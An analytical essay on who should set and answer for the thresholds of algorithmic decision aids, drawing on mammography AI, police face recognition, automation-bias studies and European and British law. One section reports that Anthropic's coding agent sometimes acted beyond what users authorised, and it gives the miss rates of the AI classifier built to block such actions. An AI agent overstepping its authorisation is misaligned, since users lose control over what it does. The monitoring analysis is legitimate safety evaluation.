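Ben Green's objection is aimed at the laws and guidelines that rely on reviewers. He examined 41 policy documents on human oversight of government algorithms, including 23 proposed or enacted laws. They restrict decisions made solely by machine, insist that officials keep their discretion, or demand oversight that is "meaningful". Green argues that all of these assume people can oversee algorithms effectively, and that most of the research suggests they can't. People follow wrong advice, and when they do override an algorithm they often make the result worse. (How often reviewers catch errors is a question for measurement, and the results vary. Green himself cites an evaluation of a child welfare tool in Pennsylvania in which staff overrode many of its errors.)

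Green adds that requiring oversight does harm if it doesn't work, because it reassures the public about tools that agencies should have fixed or rejected and lets agency leaders and vendors shift blame to the people who use them. After Detroit police wrongfully arrested a Black man because of a false face recognition match, the companies behind the system blamed the way officers had used it. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigation and said that "it wasn't facial recognition that failed". The department disciplined the detective and a commanding officer. Yet the chief had put the system's error rate at 96 per cent. Green thinks the chief and the vendors were more responsible than the officers, because they had chosen to put such a tool into use.

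The 96 per cent figure can support either side. If 24 matches in 25 are wrong, an arrest on a match alone is inexcusable, and the detective should have known that. It is also hard to defend giving detectives such matches without making sure they would check them. But blaming the detective need not excuse the chief. The detective can be fully answerable for the arrest, and the chief fully answerable for making such arrests likely. Green shows that, in practice, officials blame the person who approves to avoid being held responsible themselves.

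Green's argument about overrides is weaker. He writes that if policymakers trust an algorithm only when people override it often, they should improve it or stop using it. That does not follow, because a rough first sift followed by a careful check can work very well. In the worked example, the diligent reviewer overrides most flags to good effect. Green's point does hold when nobody has established that the check is careful, and he asks agencies to provide that evidence before they adopt a tool. He does not propose abolishing human review.

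### Does accountability make people check?

Defenders of reviewer responsibility can accept much of this and still argue that reviewers would check even less if they were not held responsible. Psychologists have tested this claim, and the results are mixed.

People can follow a machine when they know better. In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka describes students doing a simulated flying task with an automated aid. They knew that the aid sometimes made mistakes and that their gauges never did. The aid gave six instructions that the gauges contradicted, and the students followed an average of 3.92 of them. Only one student followed none. The students estimated that 82 per cent of the aid's instructions were correct, when 94 per cent were, so overestimating its accuracy doesn't explain why they followed it.

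In a later experiment, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) told some participants that they would be accountable for their overall performance. *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023) reports that these participants checked the automation more and made better decisions than the others. This is the best evidence for the incentive argument, but the result has not carried over well to other settings. *Automation Bias*, by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, found that imposing accountability on professional pilots made no significant difference. Pilots who already felt accountable did check more and make fewer errors, but they may have been the more conscientious ones.

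In *Check the box!*, Kupfer and colleagues ran their own test with 93 people, mostly students, who used an AI dashboard to choose five of ten job applicants. The dashboard overrated two unsuitable applicants and underrated a good one. The researchers told one group that European data protection law obliged them to verify the ratings, that they were responsible for the decision and that they would have to explain their reasoning. They told another group that similar systems make errors. Measured by time, clicks and pages opened, the group told about errors put more effort into checking than a control group, but the group told about their responsibility did not. Yet people in the responsibility group were more likely than the others to say afterwards that they had checked the dashboard because they felt responsible. The sample was too small to rule out a modest effect, but the result casts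 doubt on relying on a signed statement of responsibility to make people check.

Liu and Wu studied the question with 96 licensed physicians. The physicians diagnosed ten written cases, saw ChatGPT's advice and, if they disagreed with it, could change their diagnoses. The researchers told one group that the physician was fully responsible and another that physicians and the AI's developers shared responsibility equally. A third group received reminders about responsibility when they and the AI disagreed. The control group received no statement about responsibility.

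| Group | Final diagnoses correct |
|---|---|
| Control | 59.2% |
| Full responsibility | 59.6% |
| Equal sharing | 49.6% |
| Reminders at disagreement | 71.7% |

Full responsibility made no difference, perhaps because doctors assume that they are responsible anyway. The results for equal sharing give the incentive argument some support. That group was less accurate than the full responsibility group, though the difference was barely significant, and its confidence matched its accuracy much less well than the control group's did. Because each group had only 24 physicians and nobody's licence was at risk, these results only hint that dividing responsibility can make people careless. The reminders had the clearest effect, and a developer or deployer has to provide them as part of the software.

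Real consequences may work better than statements of responsibility. *Raising the Stakes* (2024) found that people used AI advice more appropriately when the stakes were higher, and were better at discounting it when it was wrong. But the consequences have to match the harm. The formula for the reviewer's own threshold weighs the harm that each kind of error does to everyone affected, whereas a reviewer who fears blame will tend to weigh the harm to themselves. If a doctor can expect a lawsuit for dismissing a correct alert and nothing for approving a false alarm, the safest course is to approve almost everything, which is what personal liability was meant to prevent. Fear of blame can also push reviewers to reject recommendations. Green reports that American judges frequently override recommendations to release defendants and detain them instead, and one plausible reason is that a released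 defendant who commits a crime makes the news, while a needless detention seldom does. For accountability to improve the review, a deployer has to hold people to account for both kinds of error, which requires finding out which of the rejected flags were correct.

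## The view that whoever fixes the setting is responsible

In the worked example, switching from the strict threshold to the lenient one leads the near-automatic approver to sign off 8,465 more false positives without doing anything differently. Whoever switched the threshold caused the increase, which is the main reason for holding them responsible.

A threshold is a policy that trades one kind of error against the other across thousands of cases. A reviewer usually can't change it and may not be able to see it. A breast screening service in Birmingham ran Mia, mammogram-reading software from Kheiron Medical Technologies, alongside its own staff for eight months. According to *A Prospective Analysis of Screen Detected Cancers* (Smith, Walker-Stabeler and colleagues, 2024), the software gave a yes or no on recalling each woman and marked the suspicious regions. A reviewer who receives only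 a yes can't judge whether the threshold was sensible.

### How much evidence is enough

Philosophers of science have argued about this kind of decision for decades. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, pointed out that scientists accept or reject hypotheses on evidence that is never conclusive, so they have to decide when it is strong enough. The answer depends on how bad a mistake would be. A scientist should want much better evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call the risk of being wrong in such a judgement *inductive risk*, a term Carl Hempel introduced.

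Rudner wanted to know how sure the Manhattan Project scientists had to be that the first atomic bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, why they thought that was sure enough, and whether they had ever consciously asked themselves the question. The same questions apply to any system that makes recommendations. When a screening system flags a woman for possible cancer, somebody has decided how strong the evidence must be to recall her, even if they thought of that decision as a technical matter.

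Richard Jeffrey objected in 1956 that scientists should not accept or reject hypotheses. Karaca (2021), in *Values and inductive risk in machine learning modelling*, retells his example of a polio vaccine that might contain live virus. A doctor deciding whether to inoculate a child needs to be surer that the vaccine is safe than a vet deciding whether to inoculate a monkey. If the scientist declares it safe or unsafe, the verdict will suit at most one of them. Jeffrey wanted the scientist to give both of them a probability and let each decide. Rudner had already argued that stating a probability also means accepting a hypothesis, namely that the probability is correct.

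Philosophers still disagree about who was right, but the answer matters less for thresholds than for science. Jeffrey accepted that anyone who acts on a probability has to weigh the consequences. He objected to the scientist doing it for them. His position implies that a recommender's developer should supply scores and its deployer should choose the threshold. Software that outputs only "recall" or "no recall" does not allow this.

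Heather Douglas extended Rudner's argument in 2000 to earlier steps of research, including the choice of methods and the interpretation of data. Karaca applies a similar argument to the construction of AI classifiers. During training, a learning algorithm adjusts a model to reduce its errors on past cases. If it counts all errors equally and cancer is rare, a model that labels everyone healthy will score almost perfectly and find no cancer. Developers therefore often give one kind of error more weight, and Karaca argues that they can choose the weights only by judging how much risk the model's users can accept. Citing Justin Biddle on the choice of test data, he adds that requiring the data not to discriminate depends on a view of fairness. But he holds that measuring how well a finished model fits its test data involves neither kind of judgement.

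In *Values in machine learning*, Sterkenburg (2025) thinks some arguments of this type are too hasty, because developers often have good technical reasons for their choices. He agrees that other values also affect how developers put those reasons into practice. So even a developer that leaves the threshold entirely to the deployer may have built a judgement about harm into the scores.

### The case for holding the deployer responsible

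The base rate, the seriousness of errors and the share of them the reviewer catches all vary from place to place, and the deployer is usually best placed to find these out. It can follow up its own cases, ask the people its decisions affect and test its own staff.

Medicine has a method for turning a view about harm into a threshold. Suppose that treating someone who is ill does an amount of good G, and treating someone who is well does an amount of harm L. A doctor should treat when the probability of disease, p, makes p × G larger than (1 − p) × L. *Decision curve analysis revisited* gives the resulting cut-off, the *threshold probability*:

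threshold probability = L ÷ (L + G)

If missing a cancer is nine times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy, the threshold is 1 ÷ (1 + 9), or 10 per cent. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, suggest a way to work out the ratio without asking a doctor to state it. A doctor who would do at most ten biopsies to find one dangerous cancer is using a threshold of 10 per cent.

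Pauker and Kassirer used the same kind of reasoning in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* to decide when a doctor should test or treat a patient. They took each test's hit rate and false-alarm rate as given. Mungan, in *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making*, points out that many tests produce a continuous score, so the test's best cut-off depends on how likely the disease was before testing. Ignoring this makes testing look less useful than it is, and treats the cut-off as fixed when somebody chose it.

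*Decision curve analysis*, which Vickers and Elkin introduced in 2006, uses the threshold probability to judge whether a test or model is worth using at all. It calculates a *net benefit*:

net benefit = base rate × hit rate − (1 − base rate) × false-alarm rate × w

Here w is the odds at the threshold probability, so at 10 per cent it is 1 ÷ 9. In an example from Vickers and colleagues, 10 per cent of men with a raised blood marker have dangerous prostate cancer. A second test detects 40 per cent of these cancers and gives a false alarm for 10 per cent of the other men. At a threshold of 10 per cent, the net benefit of using the test to choose whom to biopsy is 0.04 − 0.01, or 0.03, which is equivalent to finding three cancers in every 100 men with no unnecessary biopsies. The net benefit of a biopsy for every man is zero, because the harm of the unnecessary biopsies equals the benefit of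 finding the cancers.

If a missed cancer is 30 times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy, w is 1 ÷ 30. The test's net benefit rises to 0.037, but that of a biopsy for everyone rises to 0.07, so the test is no longer worth using. A decision curve plots net benefit over a range of thresholds. In this example, the lines for the test and for a biopsy for everyone cross at a threshold of about 7 per cent. A hospital can therefore decide whether to use the test without agreeing on an exact ratio, provided everyone's preferred threshold is on the same side of 7 per cent.

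Breast screening provides evidence that local knowledge matters when setting a threshold. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of Google's mammogram reader, with a threshold set using data from 2016. In 2023 the team ran the system at two London screening services without affecting anyone's care. It recommended recalling 11.3 per cent of women at one service and 12.3 per cent at the other, while the first human reader recalled 3.8 and 5.3 per cent. After about two weeks the team reset the threshold using the new local data, and the system's rates fell to 6.7 and 10 per cent. The system distinguished cancers from other cases as well as it had on the older images, so the high initial recall rates came mainly from an unsuitable threshold.

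One threshold may not suit a whole screening programme. Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026), in *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, applied a commercial system to 22,673 past mammograms from a Swiss programme that used three models of X-ray machine. A common threshold flagged 23.5 per cent of the images from the Siemens machines but only 5 per cent from the Philips machines, where it missed 12 of the 33 cancers that ordinary screening had found. With a separate threshold for each model, misses fell to eight on the Philips machines and rose from two to four on the Siemens machines. Flags fell by almost a third overall, and the detection rate hardly changed. A woman's chance of having a cancer missed thus depended partly on which machine her local site had bought, and only someone who knew about the machines could change that.

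### A threshold that moved when nobody changed it

A deployer can also lose control of its threshold without noticing. De Vries and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of Different Mammography Systems on Artificial Intelligence Performance*, ran Kheiron's Mia system on 55,916 past screenings from the Grampian region of Scotland. At Kheiron's predefined threshold, a score of 0.1117, Mia would have recalled 47.7 per cent of the women, whereas the screening service had recalled 5 per cent. Screening had found cancer in fewer than 2 per cent of the women above that threshold, so a score of 0.1117 can't be read as an 11 per cent chance of cancer. A deployer that has decided how many unnecessary recalls it would accept to find one more cancer therefore can't convert that ratio directly into a threshold on this score.

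Kheiron used a sample of local results to calculate a new threshold of 0.2938. The researchers then saw Mia's recall rate jump on a different date for each X-ray machine. Information stored with the images showed that each jump followed an update to the machine's software. Mia's monthly recall rate rose from between 8 and 13 per cent before the update to between 24 and 39 per cent after it, although neither the AI nor the threshold had changed. The first human reader's recall rate stayed low throughout. Kheiron then calculated a separate threshold for each version of the machine software, which brought the overall rate to 13 per cent.

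Because the study used old images, the jump affected no patients. In live use, it would have roughly tripled the number of flags without any decision by the screening service or Kheiron. Whoever had approved the threshold of 0.2938 would still have seen that value on the screen. Responsibility for a threshold therefore has to include monitoring its effects after someone sets it.

Updates to the AI itself may have similar effects. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *Attention turns to value of AI updates in breast screening*, researchers have often studied AI in mammography but have not examined the effects of new versions in depth. Some updates change little. *Monitoring AI Software Updates in Mammography* describes a British test of two versions of the Lunit Insight MMG system on 600 difficult cases. The false-alarm rate was 12.6 per cent for the old version and 11.8 per cent for the new, and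 overall accuracy did not differ significantly. Hospitals already used the same cases to test human readers, so checking the update was fairly quick.

### The case for holding the developer responsible

Some deployers can't change the threshold, and many others could not do it well. Kheiron's recalculation for Grampian used 16,204 screenings with 200 confirmed cancers, more cancers than the region's screening finds in a year. De Vries and colleagues expect many screening centres would lack the expertise to adjust a threshold themselves or struggle to collect enough data to do so.

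Deployers in this position are likely to keep the default, as clinics did with the early HIV tests. *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?* describes Transpara, another mammogram reader, which marks suspicious regions that score above 60 out of 100 unless the user picks a different number. A hospital that can't tell what would happen at 50 or 70 has little reason to move from 60, and the developer can predict that. If the product gives only a yes or no and has no setting to change, the developer alone has chosen the threshold.

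Anthropic, an AI company, has published the figures behind one such decision. Its AI coding agent, Claude Code, edits files and runs commands on a user's computer, and normally asks the user to approve commands. In March 2026 the company described a mode in which another AI system approves or blocks them. A false alarm here means blocking a harmless action, and a miss means allowing a dangerous one. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives error rates for a quick first stage alone and for the full pipeline, which rechecks whatever the first stage would block.

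| | Harmless actions blocked | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Full pipeline | 0.4% | 17% |

The company measured false alarms on 10,000 actions from its employees' work and misses on 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user had authorised. It chose the full pipeline. The 17 per cent miss rate represents about nine of the 52 cases, and with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 per cent.

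Choosing the full pipeline over the first stage alone implies a judgment about harm. The full pipeline blocks 8.1 fewer of every 100 harmless actions but misses 10.4 more of every 100 dangerous ones. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, it avoids about 780 needless blocks for each extra dangerous action it lets through, so it is the better choice only if a dangerous action is less than about 780 times as bad as a needless block. If one action in 100 is dangerous, the limit is about 77.

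Anthropic's account gives neither a base rate nor a cost ratio, but Anthropic reports that a needless block usually makes the agent retry only once. Deleting a company's main database is surely worse than 780 retries, but deleting a file that the user can restore in a minute may not be. Needless blocks also count toward a limit of 20 per session, after which the agent stops and asks for help. At the first stage's rate, a long task would reach that limit after about 235 harmless actions.

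Anthropic writes that whether 17 per cent is acceptable "depends on what you're comparing against". The mode is a large improvement for people who previously let the agent run with no checks, but arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully approves every action, though the company also reports that users accept 93 per cent of the requests they see. Anthropic warns against using the mode in place of careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure.

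Users can edit the lists of what the system should trust, block or exempt, but the rest of its instructions are the same for everyone. An ordinary user could not have measured either error rate. Anthropic is therefore responsible for the balance it chose, while a company that ignores the warning and uses the mode on critical systems is responsible for that decision. Publishing the rates makes this division fair, because users can know what they are accepting. A developer that supplied a default without error rates would have a much weaker case for holding its customers responsible.

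### What a responsible decision would record

Rudner thought that scientists should be precise about which value judgements they were making. Ignoring those judgements would not make scientists more objective, he argued, and making them unconsciously left part of the method "scientifically out of control". One page would be enough to set out the value judgements behind a threshold. The table shows what a deployer might write for the worked example if it chose the lenient threshold and expected diligent reviewers.

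| Entry | Example | When to reconsider it |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | Flags 89% of true cases and 10% of others; versions of all software listed | The share of cases flagged moves away from 10.8% |
| Base rate | 1%, with its source | Follow-up finds more or fewer true cases |
| Cost ratio | A miss is 20 times as bad as a false positive, with reasons | The system gets a new use, or affected people object |
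| Reviewers | Catch 80% of wrong flags and reject 5% of correct ones | A test with planted errors gives different rates |
| Signatory | A named person who can change the setting or suspend the system | That person leaves or loses the authority |
| Review | After two weeks, then every six months, and after any software change | A review date passes without a review |

Anyone can use the formula that includes the reviewer to check whether the setting follows from the other entries. If follow-up shows that the base rate is 0.1 per cent, the best S rises from about 1 to 10.5 and the false-alarm rate should fall to about 1.4 per cent. The deployer can correct the setting without debating again how bad a miss is.

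The record also helps show who made which mistake. An analyst may have got the base rate wrong, or a manager may have assumed a catch rate that nobody had measured. If the facts were right and the harm was still unacceptable, the fault lies in the cost ratio, which the signatory has to defend.

The share of cases flagged is the easiest entry to monitor because nobody has to wait for outcomes. A weekly count would have revealed the jump in Grampian. Smaller shifts are harder to spot. Kelly and colleagues found that the women who came for screening varied widely from week to week, which made it difficult to tell a real change from chance.

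### Costs, committees and profit

Setting a threshold requires only the ratio between two harms, not a value for each. Many people feel that harms like a missed cancer or a wrongful arrest can't be given a value, and *Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning*, a paper on radiotherapy, states that the gains and losses are unknown in most applications and impossible to measure. *Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models* suggests finding the ratio by asking about common medical practice, or comparing results over a range of ratios.

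A setter who uses a purely statistical rule still makes this judgement. Blum and colleagues chose their thresholds with the Youden index, which picks the point where the hit rate exceeds the false-alarm rate by the most. The index has no term for how bad each kind of error is, but S is 1 at the point it picks. With 130 cancers in 22,673 mammograms, an S of 1 is best only if a missed cancer is about 173 times as bad as a false alarm. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* used a threshold that gave the AI the same false-alarm rate as the average radiologist, which adopts whatever balance radiologists already strike between the two errors. Either choice may be reasonable, but both imply a view of how much worse a missed cancer is than a false alarm, and somebody ought to be able to defend that view.

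A better version of the objection is that the ratio varies from clinician to clinician and from patient to patient, as *Decision curve analysis revisited* notes. A doctor can ask each patient, but a screening programme usually has to choose for thousands of women who would not all choose alike. No method of measurement will remove that disagreement. The setter can record the range of views and explain the choice, but some people will still be subject to a threshold they would have rejected.

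Another difficulty is that several parties may have helped set the threshold. The developer may have supplied the default, a technical team installed it and a clinical committee approved it, so each can blame the others. Requiring someone to sign for the setting establishes who has to answer questions about it. But if a junior manager has to sign for a setting that only the developer can change, the requirement can create a new moral crumple zone, so the signatory needs the power to change the setting or suspend the system. Signing also shouldn't release everyone else from responsibility. A developer that overstated the system's hit rate is still responsible for the misses that follow.

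The most serious problem is that a deployer may gain from one kind of error. In Karaca's main example, a bank uses a classifier to decide who gets credit, and the cost ratio reflects how the bank itself balances financial risk against security. Suppose a default costs the bank £10,000 and turning away a reliable borrower costs it £1,000 in lost profit. The bank does best by refusing anyone whose chance of default is above 1 in 11, or about 9 per cent. Suppose refusal also costs the reliable borrower £4,000. If the bank had to count that loss, the threshold would rise to 33 per cent. The bank refuses applicants whose chance of default is between 9 and 33 per cent because it leaves borrowers' losses out of the calculation.

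Police forces have a similar interest in getting leads, and British police chiefs dropped a stricter face-matching threshold after forces complained that it produced too few leads. Even if the bank filled in every line of a threshold record honestly, with a correct base rate and a named signatory, it would still be choosing the cost ratio, though others could then criticize its choice.

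## The view that an outside authority should set or approve the threshold

Borrowers have no say in how a bank weighs mistaken refusals against bad loans, and passers-by have no say in the threshold of a police camera. Criticism does little for a borrower the bank has already refused. A legislature or regulator could require deployers to count these people's losses when setting the threshold.

Oswald, McCartney and colleagues (2026) argue in *Government consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use* that match thresholds in British policing "embed normative judgments about acceptable risks and error allocation". They want a regulator to review changes to thresholds, and legally backed codes of practice to cover how forces may change them, which error rates to monitor and what values should guide the setting. They add that liberal societies set match thresholds conservatively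 because their priority is to avoid convicting innocent people. This reasoning applies better when a match leads straight to an arrest than when it leads a detective to make a phone call.

The threshold also affects how errors are divided between groups. Suppose innocent people in a minority tend to score half a standard deviation higher than innocent people in the majority, perhaps because the software learned from fewer photographs of the minority. A threshold that flags 100 of every 10,000 innocent people in the majority will flag about 340 of every 10,000 in the minority. A looser threshold that flags 1,000 in the majority will flag about 2,170 in the minority. The ratio between the groups falls from 3.4 to 2.2, but the gap grows from 240 people per 10,000 to 1,170. Whether the looser threshold is fairer is a political question, and a police force's technical team has no special standing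 to answer it.

Another argument for an outside authority is consistency. London's Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police run their live cameras at a threshold of 0.64, while Essex has used a setting of 55 on another company's software, according to Biometric Update's *UK regulators pan patchwork policy for law enforcement facial recognition*. Forces can lower their thresholds without asking a judge. Oswald and colleagues found that the 43 forces of England and Wales often solve the same problems separately with incompatible tools, and warn of a "postcode lottery". In a survey for the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, 91 per cent thought that all UK forces should follow the same rules on face recognition, but only 42 per cent thought that they did, according to the ICO's *Information Commissioner's response to Home Office Consultation on a new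 legal framework* (2026).

The ICO also argues that many minor harms across a population should not be added up to justify an intrusive use that seriously harms a few people. The formulas that earlier sections used to calculate the best threshold do add harms up this way, so recovering enough stolen bicycles would eventually outweigh a wrongful arrest. Someone who agrees with the ICO needs a limit that holds however large the total benefit is, and a deployer that gains from that total is poorly placed to impose such a limit on itself.

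### Standards of proof

Legislatures and courts already decide how sure other people must be before they act. In England a civil claim has to be more likely true than not, a criminal court has to be sure of guilt, and an arrest requires only reasonable grounds for suspicion. Each standard implies how bad one kind of error is relative to the other. "More likely than not" treats the two errors as equally bad. The jurist William Blackstone thought it better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer, which implies a threshold of 10 ÷ 11, or 91 per cent. The law sets these standards rather than leaving them to each judge or officer, and it can presumably do the same for the machines that advise them.

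A weakness of the comparison is that these standards are expressed in words, not numbers, and apply to all the evidence in a case, whereas a face-matching score reflects one comparison of two photographs. The law of armed conflict likewise makes commanders weigh expected civilian harm against military advantage without giving them a number. Legislatures do sometimes fix a number, as the Road Traffic Act 1988 did when it set the limit for drivers at 35 micrograms of alcohol in 100 millilitres of breath. That works because a microgram is the same on every approved device, but similarity scores have no common unit. Oswald and colleagues point out that companies use different scales, and that a score means little until tests have linked it to error rates in the setting where the police will use it.

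### When a score is already a decision

European data protection law gives people some protection from automated decisions but sets no threshold. The leading case is *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union that lawyers usually call the SCHUFA ruling. A lender in Germany refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a credit agency, supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what it knew and demanded that it erase data she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it calculated scores, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its clients, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

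Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The Court held that "decision" is broad enough to cover the calculation of a score, and SCHUFA calculated its scores automatically. The scores also had a significant effect, because the German court had found that banks refuse the loan "in almost all cases" when the score is too low. So where the recipient gives the score a "determining role", producing the score is itself an automated decision. Article 22 prohibits such a decision unless it is necessary for a contract, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent.

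The Court was worried that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain its scoring, and the bank could not explain it because it did not have the information.

The near-automatic approver in the worked example accepts more than 95 per cent of flags. On the Court's reasoning, a system whose flags almost always lead to action may already have made the decision, even if a person approves it afterwards. But the approval rate is poor evidence of who decided, since a perfect reviewer of a very precise system would also approve nearly everything. A court would have to ask about the catch rate to find out whether the reviewer's judgement made any difference.

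The ruling also has limits. Verfassungsblog (2023) notes that the Court relied on the German court's description of how banks behave, so another case could depend on different evidence. The GDPR does not govern police investigations, which fall under a separate EU directive with a similar rule, and the judgment does not bind British courts. Most importantly, the ruling is about the score, and the Court did not need to ask who had decided how low a score must be before a bank turns an applicant down. A law that authorises automated decisions must include measures to minimise "the risk of errors", but moving a threshold reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other. The legislature could specify in that law which kind matters more.

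### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act regulates how developers build and document systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that identify faces remotely or assess people's creditworthiness. Under Articles 9 and 15, developers must test these systems against measures chosen beforehand, reach an appropriate level of accuracy and state that level in the instructions. The Act does not prescribe the measure or the level for each use. The choice of measure matters because a system that flags nobody can still score well on plain accuracy.

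Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the developer to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias, and disregard or override its output. The students' results in Skitka's flying task suggest that awareness alone may not achieve much.

The same article has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum where lawmakers consider it disproportionate. The value of a second reviewer depends on how well both reviewers check. At the lenient threshold in the worked example, adding a second diligent reviewer would cut final false positives from 1,980 to about 400 if the two reviewers' errors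 were independent, but 43 more true cases would be lost. With near-automatic approvers, adding a second would cut final false positives only from 9,405 to about 8,900. Moving to the strict threshold would leave 940 with just one such approver, so for reviewers like these the law would reduce false positives far more by regulating the threshold than by requiring a second reviewer.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due in August 2026, but an amendment that took effect on 27 July postponed them, as National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) explains. They will apply to stand-alone systems, including those for credit assessment and law enforcement, from 2 December 2027, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* by AKOS, a Slovenian regulator. For high-risk AI built into products, the date is 2 August 2028. The developer and the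 deployer will still choose the threshold in most cases after that, but they will have to document more of the basis for it.

### Meaningful human involvement in Britain

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 rewrote the British version of the rule on automated decisions. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relied on profiling. Organisations may usually still make solely automated decisions, but they must tell the person, let them respond and contest the decision, and provide human intervention if they ask. Stricter limits apply to sensitive data, which includes face data that police use to identify someone. Ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful involvement.

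If an officer's check of a face match is meaningful, the rules on solely automated decisions do not apply, which is the Home Office's position on police matching. The Act sets no minimum share of wrong flags that a reviewer must catch. A reviewer who stops one in 20 is involved in some sense, and a court might accept that this person had the time, information and authority to refuse. The test also concerns how someone reached a decision about one individual, so a force with excellent reviewers could pass it even if nobody had ever justified its threshold.

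### The November 2026 plan for police biometrics

The British government wants more specific rules for the police. In the Home Office's *Consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2025), ministers suggested that a new oversight body might set rules on testing and operating the technology, perhaps through a code approved by Parliament. They also wrote that Parliament, ministers, oversight bodies and the police should share the "burden of threshold setting". Here "threshold" means the test for when an intrusion on privacy is justified, not the score at which software reports a match.

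On 4 November 2026, the Home Office published the government's plan, *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026). The plan promises a statutory framework covering the police and other public bodies, and an independent oversight body that would take over and expand the work of existing regulators, monitor compliance and enforce standards. The Home Office announced the same day that the body will advise on standards and, in extreme cases, could seek a court injunction to stop a force from using a technology. Police technology will also need independent testing for bias.

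The Home Office has not said, either in that announcement or in its introductory summary of the proposals, who will set match thresholds. Such a rule would most likely go in the new code of practice, which the government will write in consultation with the oversight body. William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner for England and Wales, welcomed the plan, but two weeks later he was still asking, in *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), who would judge individual technologies and how national standards would emerge.

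Who writes the code affects how independent any threshold rule would be. Oswald and colleagues wanted the regulator to write it. The ICO preferred ministers, with Parliament's approval, because it thought politicians should settle conflicts between policy aims. That is a good argument for choosing the cost ratio democratically. But the Home Office is also responsible for policing, has just spent £11 million to triple the number of camera vans, and calls the technology the biggest breakthrough for catching criminals since DNA matching. Its threshold rule would be independent of individual police forces but hardly of policing as a whole. Parliament would have to provide that independence through its vote, though few members will understand what a threshold such as 0.64 means.

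### A number, a cap or a published reason

An authority that controls thresholds could fix the number, for instance by requiring every force to use at least 0.64. Compliance would be simple to inspect, but, as in Grampian, the same number can have very different effects after a software update. It would also be meaningless for the Essex software, which uses another scale. The rule would be easy to evade, too. A developer could rescale its scores so that an old 0.60 appeared as 0.64, or a force could keep the same threshold and lengthen its watchlist. If each comparison has a one-in-a-million chance of a false match, a watchlist of 1,000 faces will wrongly flag about one passer-by in 1,000, and a list of 10,000 about one in 100.

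A cap on an error rate avoids the problem of scales, because the developer or deployer has to find a setting that meets it and test again after each update. The authority must then choose which rate to cap. The table shows two possible rules for a recommender with a d′ of 2.5, as in the worked example. The first lets the system flag at most 1 per cent of the cases that are not true, and at that limit it finds 57 per cent of the true ones whatever the base rate. The second requires at least half of all flags to be correct.

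| Base rate | First rule: share of flags that are correct | Second rule: share of true cases found |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5% | 12% |
| 1% | 36% | 46% |
| 10% | 86% | 89% |

The first rule gives innocent people the same protection everywhere, but where true cases are rare, nearly all the flags that reach reviewers are wrong. The second rule keeps the flags credible by letting the system miss most of the rare cases. Someone who fears a wrongful accusation would probably prefer the first rule, while a reviewer would probably prefer the second. Neither rule limits missed cases, so a system that flagged nobody would comply with both. An authority that cares about missed cases must also set a minimum hit rate. A weak system may be unable to meet both that minimum and the limit on wrong flags, and the authority could reasonably refuse to permit it.

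Deployers can game a cap on false alarms by choosing how the system is tested. Clean photographs produce fewer errors than dim camera footage, and an average can hide a high error rate in one group. A system could meet a 1 per cent cap with a false-alarm rate of 0.7 per cent for nine-tenths of the population and 3.7 per cent for the rest, so the cap has to hold for each group separately. For each group, a tester needs about 3,000 innocent cases with no false alarms to be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below 1 in 1,000. Police interviewees told Oswald and colleagues that a rigorous evaluation can take up to 30 per cent of a project's budget, which tempts forces to rely on the supplier's assurances. Oswald and colleagues suggest pooling the cost nationally.

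The lightest option is a duty to publish the threshold, its error rates and the reasons for it. Some police forces already do part of this. Essex has published several paragraphs explaining its setting, and South Wales requires a full rationale before anyone lowers the threshold. The published information can stay current as the base rate or software version changes, if every change triggers a new statement. Outsiders can also test the claims. But a deployer can publish a poor reason and carry on, and a person stopped in the street is unlikely to know that the document exists, let alone have the figures needed to challenge it. Someone therefore needs the power to reject a deployer's justification.

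Caps for each group, along with published test results and a regulator that can demand changes, are better than a fixed threshold because the deployer would still choose the setting within the caps and remain responsible for it. If the law fixed the threshold, a police force that arrested the wrong person could say it had used the required setting.

### Local knowledge and delay

Regulators seldom know the local facts that a good threshold depends on, such as how carefully a team reviews flagged cases. A single national threshold would have served women at the Swiss and London screening services worse than one set competently at each service.

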